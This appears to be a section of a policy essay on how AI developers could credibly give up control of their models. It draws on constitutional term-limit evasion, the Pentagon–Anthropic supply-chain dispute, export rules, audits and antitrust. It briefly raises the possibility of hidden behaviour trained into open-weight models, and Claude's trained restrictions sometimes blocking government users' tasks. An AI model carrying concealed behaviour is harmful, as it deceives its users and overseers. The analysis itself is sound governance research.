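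A constitution can help by naming, in advance, acts that every group will treat as a breach even when another group is the victim. Weingast, in a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, gives the American election of 1800 as an example. The governing Federalists had used their powers against Thomas Jefferson's supporters. Some Federalist voters had benefited from their party's rule but agreed with Jefferson that this was illegitimate, and enough of them turned against their own president, John Adams, to vote him out of office.

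A ruler also needs officials to carry out orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that human rights laws can restrain a government by shaping what its administrators expect of one another. An official who refuses an order alone may lose their job, but the order will fail if most officials refuse it. The law helps if they all know what it forbids and know that their colleagues know too.

### A clear line and a long text

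A detailed constitution does little to coordinate resistance if people read it differently. Suppose that stopping a ruler requires five groups to act together, and each independently has an 80% chance of judging an act to be a breach. All five will judge it a breach only 33% of the time. If a clearer rule raises each group's chance to 98%, all five will do so 90% of the time.

China's government treats clear constitutional rules differently from vague ones. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) points out that the government routinely violates the constitution's protection of free speech without amending it. But when Xi Jinping wanted to remain president for more than ten years, the Communist Party had the constitution amended first. A president's years in office are easy to count, so exceeding the term limit would have been harder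 to deny than restricting speech.

*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* argues that a self-enforcing constitution must set clear public limits, benefit both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it, and serve all the politically important groups. Magna Carta had more than 60 clauses when King John accepted it in June 1215, and it allowed 25 barons to seize his castles if he broke it. About ten weeks later the pope annulled it at John's request, and civil war followed.

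In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 could be expected to last no more than about 19 years. Constitutions tended to survive longer if many groups had taken part in making them, if they were reasonably easy to amend, and if they were detailed. One explanation for why detailed constitutions lasted longer is that groups who negotiate details settle their disagreements early and have more to lose if the bargain collapses.

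A constitution's survival doesn't show that the government obeys it, though, because a government has little reason to replace a constitution it can ignore. Detail is most useful when it makes a breach easier to recognise. For a developer, "the council must sign every update" is a better rule than ten pages on responsible stewardship. It would also help to define who counts as a council member and what counts as an update.

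Easy amendment is harder to judge. A constitution that can't adapt may not survive its first serious crisis, but a ruler can use amendments to escape the limits the constitution sets.

### How presidents escape term limits

Term limits are a good test of clear rules because it is obvious when a president has exceeded them. Versteeg and colleagues identified 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when an incumbent's final permitted term was due to end. They searched news reports and scholarly work for attempts to get around the limit, counting informal proposals only if the president had taken concrete steps and the plan had caused unrest. They excluded cases still unresolved in August 2018.

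Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts to evade presidential term limits, six of which would have benefited a past or future president instead of the incumbent. Forty of the 60 succeeded. The attempts amount to about a quarter of the 234 cases studied, which is also the figure that the legal scholars Dixon and Landau take from the study, although Versteeg and colleagues' own summary says one third. An AI developer could use a version of every method used in these attempts.

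| Main method | Attempts | Successes | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Change the charter or trust agreement |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | Move the staff and models into a new company that made no promise |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Obtain a legal opinion that the promise doesn't cover the new model |
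| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 | Hand control to a council of loyal colleagues |
| Delay elections | 3 | 3 | Postpone the handover because of an emergency |

None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright, evidently because they thought an open breach would be too damaging to them. The clear limit did restrain them, but it failed to protect the purpose of the rule because they could reach the same result by means that looked lawful. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), by June 2024 the leaders of 14 African countries had held power for more than two terms after evading limits.

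Popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew support for an amendment the day before its introduction in parliament, after realising it might fail. Amendments are risky for presidents partly because a public vote or debate gives opponents a date and a cause to organise around. Quieter methods, which gave opponents less to organise around, usually succeeded, though there are only a few cases of each.

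Courts did much less to stop presidents from evading term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found only one national court that had halted an attempt, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried and failed. In about 30% of the successful evasions, courts helped the president stay. This is strong evidence against relying on judges whom the ruler can appoint or intimidate, though it doesn't prove that courts are useless, since presidents who expect to lose in court may never try.

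South Korea's constitution guards against self-serving amendments. An amendment that lengthens the president's term or allows re-election doesn't apply to the president in office when it was proposed. A developer could adopt a similar rule that delays any increase in its founders' power until the current founders have left. The rule would also have to bind any company that later acquires the models, or the founders could avoid it by moving the models to a new company.

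### Who would make a breach costly for a developer

Suppose a developer promises that an independent council must approve every update to its main model, then installs one without approval. Staff are likely to notice first, because some of them have to install it. They can also do the most damage by refusing or leaving together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. But an engineer may think the update harmless, own shares that will rise in value, and doubt that colleagues will object. Dragu and Polborn's argument suggests giving all staff the same short rule before any dispute, and a safe way to report violations, so that engineers have more reason to expect support if they refuse.

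Customers are less likely to notice, because a model can work well no matter who approved its last update. Even those who learn of the breach may disagree about whether it matters, and each has to bear the cost of switching alone. A few large customers could make a difference if their contracts let them leave without penalty once the council declared a breach. They would not each have to investigate, and they could all act at the same time.

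Investors can follow the developer more closely, and its need for capital gives them great influence. England's lenders used similar influence to protect the limits on the Crown because a king who escaped those limits might take their money. An AI company's investors may instead expect to profit if the developer breaks its commitment, which would make them like the group that the ruler pays to stay quiet. Lenders would have more reason to object if a breach required the developer to repay them immediately, with a penalty.

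Courts should be more useful against a company than against a president, since a company doesn't choose its judges or command the police. A court can decide whether the developer broke its promise and order it to reverse the breach. But somebody with a right to sue has to bring the case, and the promise has to be precise enough for a judge to act on it quickly.

Rivals have the expertise to recognise a breach and a reason to publicise it, though outsiders may discount their claims because of that motive. A rival can also hire engineers who resign, which makes the engineers' threat to leave more credible. But if the breach gives the developer a lead, rivals may prefer to drop their own promises. They would be better enforcers if they had all signed the same agreement and any company that breached it lost access to something they all shared.

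None of these groups is likely to notice the breach, agree that it is one and punish it without help from the others. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue that a recognised institution can coordinate punishment by many separate people by declaring which acts are wrongful. They question the common assumption that law needs a central enforcer. An independent council could coordinate punishment of a developer in this way even if it had no power over the machines. It would publish a yes or no ruling on the breach within days, and the staff, customers and lenders would already know what each had agreed to do in response.

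### Where the comparison fails

A company's promises are easier to enforce than a ruler's. A state can fine a company, seize its property and imprison its managers. Customers and employees can leave without crossing a border, though the most determined critics may be the first to go. Founders can also give up power more safely than many presidents, since a founder who loses control of a company usually remains free and rich. Weingast, again as quoted by Econlib, argues that governments suppress opposition partly because losing office can be dangerous in countries without secure liberties.

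Other differences make rulers' promises more credible than developers'. Citizens live under the government they may need to resist, and large numbers of them can protest. Most people an AI developer could harm cannot vote in the company or withhold work from it. They could take part in the arrangement only through elected representatives or a public authority with a right to sue.

A king needed soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, and each of them could refuse an order. A developer may need fewer employees as its AI systems take over more of the work. If those systems follow the founders' instructions, breaking a promise to give up control might require the cooperation of five people instead of a hundred, which would make the promise less credible. The developer could preserve some of the restraint that employees provided by giving outsiders control over approvals that its AI systems can't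 bypass.

England's settlement also followed decades of conflict, including a civil war and several failed constitutions. Its parties had seen what happened when a king broke his word, and they knew who was willing to fight. AI developers and the people around them have little comparable experience, so an agreement between them would depend much more on untested expectations.

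## Whether governments let developers give up control

Unlike national rulers, AI developers are subject to a higher authority that can enforce their promises. A government can hold a developer to a promise to give up control, but it can also prevent the developer from making that promise or demand the control for itself.

### Why governments want someone in charge

Officials find it easier to regulate a system if somebody can carry out their orders. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported the suspension on 13 June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control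 order*. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

One letter was enough because Anthropic ran the models itself. If strangers had already downloaded the weights, no company could have complied. The order therefore gives officials a reason to keep developers from giving up the ability to shut down their models. It also gives developers little idea of what they may do. Partly for that reason, Hendrix (2026) saw it as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system of regulation, in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

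Legislators can require a developer to keep some control. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill exempted copies outside the developer's control, so companies could still have published weights, but a stricter law could drop that exemption. Licensing could also discourage developers from giving up control, because a developer that handed a model to thousands of voters might no longer be able to meet the regulator's conditions and could lose its licence.

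Liability also discourages developers from giving up only part of their control. In 2021 the founders of bZx, a trading service on Ethereum, transferred it to its token holders. One founder said that when regulators asked them to comply, they would be unable to do anything because they had given everything to the community. The American derivatives regulator still fined the founders and their company $250,000, partly because the founders had kept voting with their tokens. It later won a judgment of about $644,000 against the token holders' organisation.

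In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital money came from. The court held that the contracts weren't property because nobody could own or control them.

These cases suggest that people who can still intervene in a system may be held responsible for what it does. This is a problem for the limited emergency power described earlier, because the three duty officers who could suspend the hospitals' model might be sued whenever they decided not to. Few people would accept the job unless a law protected officers who acted in good faith.

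### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments can also use their position as customers to pressure developers. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks targets without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

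According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but wanted to keep those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract. The memo also required models "free from usage policy constraints", according to the law firm Jones Walker.

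On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of the 27th to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War emergency law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Either action would have overridden Anthropic's limits, though the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

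Amodei refused. Lawfare reports that the government apparently dropped the threat of compulsion in favour of the designation and a ban. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws.

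Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic a hostile party, but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. This is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted different terms more than it feared the company. Anthropic had a great deal to lose by refusing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

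### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because each law has its own route for appeals.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude | No, it could not reach or change installed copies | Yes, through restrictions it had trained into the model |
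| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retreated from its main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into its technology. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the company's right to free speech, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

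The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile actors. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception.

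The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Timing may have mattered too. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, because it was reluctant to manage the military's suppliers during a war. An outside enforcer is less useful to a developer if it defers to the government during crises, when the government is most tempted to demand control.

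On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic objected that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

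### When influence over a model counts as a risk

Anthropic had already given up a lot of control over the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But the undisputed evidence in California was that Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, alter an installed copy or switch it off. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers would test first. Anthropic's ban on surveillance and autonomous attacks was only a contract term, so the company had no technical way to enforce it.

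The appeals court relied on the influence Anthropic still had. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks. The California order gives one example, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. That dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. According to the California order, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

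The Pentagon's concern is still reasonable. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of essential technology. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them for permission whenever it needed an exception. A commander can't depend on that during an attack. This is a reason to buy a different model, but not to tell every military contractor to cut ties with Anthropic.

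The ruling could also affect developers that hand control to someone else. Because the law covers "any person", an independent council might count as a supply chain risk if it could withhold updates from the Pentagon or forbid some uses. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor definitely becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable. The more reliably a council could stop misuse, the stronger the Pentagon's case for excluding the model would be. A developer might then have to choose between government contracts and a credible outside check.

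### Open models from the other country

American politicians distrust Chinese open-weight models, even though publishing a model's weights seems to answer the fear of remote interference, since the developer can't recall them. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees released on 20 November. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

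The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models instead. A developer in China can't switch off a copy running in California, but it might have trained hidden behaviour into the model before release. Giving up control of a finished model doesn't remove suspicion about how the developer made it. A ban could also make existing copies much less useful to companies that want federal work.

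China's government proposed its own export rules on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not giving foreigners access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company would therefore need permission to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, but not to let the same customer use it on the company's own machines. This would favour arrangements in which the developer keeps control, whether or not the government intends that.

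China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Developers would need a license, through a simplified process, to export restricted technology as open source. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, so the draft would not amount to a ban on open models. But a Chinese developer that promises to publish its next model might need the state's permission to keep that promise. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

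### Auditors under the 2026 accord

A government can also make developers' promises easier to believe. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December.

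Auditors could check some claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as who holds the keys needed to update a model. But companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors who want to keep a client will have some reason to be lenient. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so auditors will start work without them.

Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignored its auditor would not automatically face a penalty. The government could still punish it, for example by withholding contracts. Anthropic's experience suggests that such threats can be very costly, but that officials may use them for purposes other than safety. A law that required audits, let the auditor report publicly and set a fixed penalty would leave much less to officials' discretion.

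### Promises between rivals

Developers could strengthen their promises by making them jointly, since each would have less reason to fear that a rival would gain by not doing the same. American antitrust law makes this risky because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to slow down, but if several agree to do so, customers can argue that the companies conspired to sell them less.

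AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, so the claim may well fail. The lawsuit could still make companies more cautious about discussing joint limits.

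A good motive might not protect developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

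Antitrust law is likely to cause the least trouble for promises that require little of the companies, such as sharing information about dangerous flaws. It is a bigger obstacle to a promise to pause on the condition that named competitors also pause. Rivals that agreed to stop dealing with any company that broke the pact could also face claims of an illegal boycott. The government can solve this problem by legally requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions, since none of them would then need an agreement with the others.

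### Governments that need to bind themselves

A government that guarantees a developer's promise must itself be credible. Countries face a related problem with each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use far more powerful AI to destroy them. If the United States seemed likely to develop such AI, rivals might fear for their survival and attack first.

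They give two reasons why this is difficult. First, a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and more powerful. Second, a government's intentions can change because new leaders take office or the prospect of dominance changes the current ones. Developers have the same problems when their models improve or a new chief executive takes over.

An invented example shows why some costly gestures don't help. Suppose a government would gain 100 by using its advantage. If it spends 20 now to demonstrate good faith, that 20 is gone whatever it does later, so it still gains 100 by breaking its promise. An aggressive government would pay 20 to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. If it instead deposits 120 that it will forfeit by breaking the promise, breaking it leaves the government 20 worse off. Patell and Guest consider deposits of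 this kind among the more promising options, but note that even very large ones may be too small. If the gain rises to 1,000, a deposit of 120 is no longer a deterrent. Somebody would also have to keep the money safe from the most powerful country in the world.

Patell and Guest also consider making an attack impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to help. Rivals would then have to verify that no secret system existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A harmless model could also help develop a dangerous successor. Similar objections apply to a developer that deletes its model but keeps the staff and machines to train another.

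Patell and Guest still think a partial assurance might be enough to prevent an attack, because rivals are unlikely to be certain that the United States will gain such an advantage or use it against them. They suggest combining several measures, including diplomacy, limits on AI systems and changes to government institutions. This seems more realistic than looking for one unbreakable promise, though several weak measures could all fail together if the same president could cancel each of them.

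### Enforcing a promise and cancelling it

Unlike a trust or council, a government can enforce a commitment by demanding records, fining companies, and imposing the same rule on every competitor. State attorneys general helped preserve the OpenAI nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors.

The Pentagon, by contrast, used the government's power to remove limits it had previously accepted. It had worked with Claude under the two restrictions since 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 while they were in force. It later changed its position because it needed the technology and its political leaders objected to the restrictions.

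The difference probably lies in what the officials wanted from the companies. The attorneys general didn't need OpenAI's models to do their jobs, whereas the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits. Two cases can't establish a rule, but governments may well enforce promises that protect the public from a company more reliably than promises that restrict the government itself.

A developer can reduce this risk by seeking enforcement from multiple officials who have no need for its system. Anthropic won in one federal court while losing in another, and the president doesn't control state attorneys general. A developer could also give people in several countries a share of the keys needed to change a model, so that no single government could compel enough keyholders to change it. But national security rules may prevent this. Under the Commerce Department's order of June 2026,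 foreign keyholders would have lost access to the models they were supposed to oversee.
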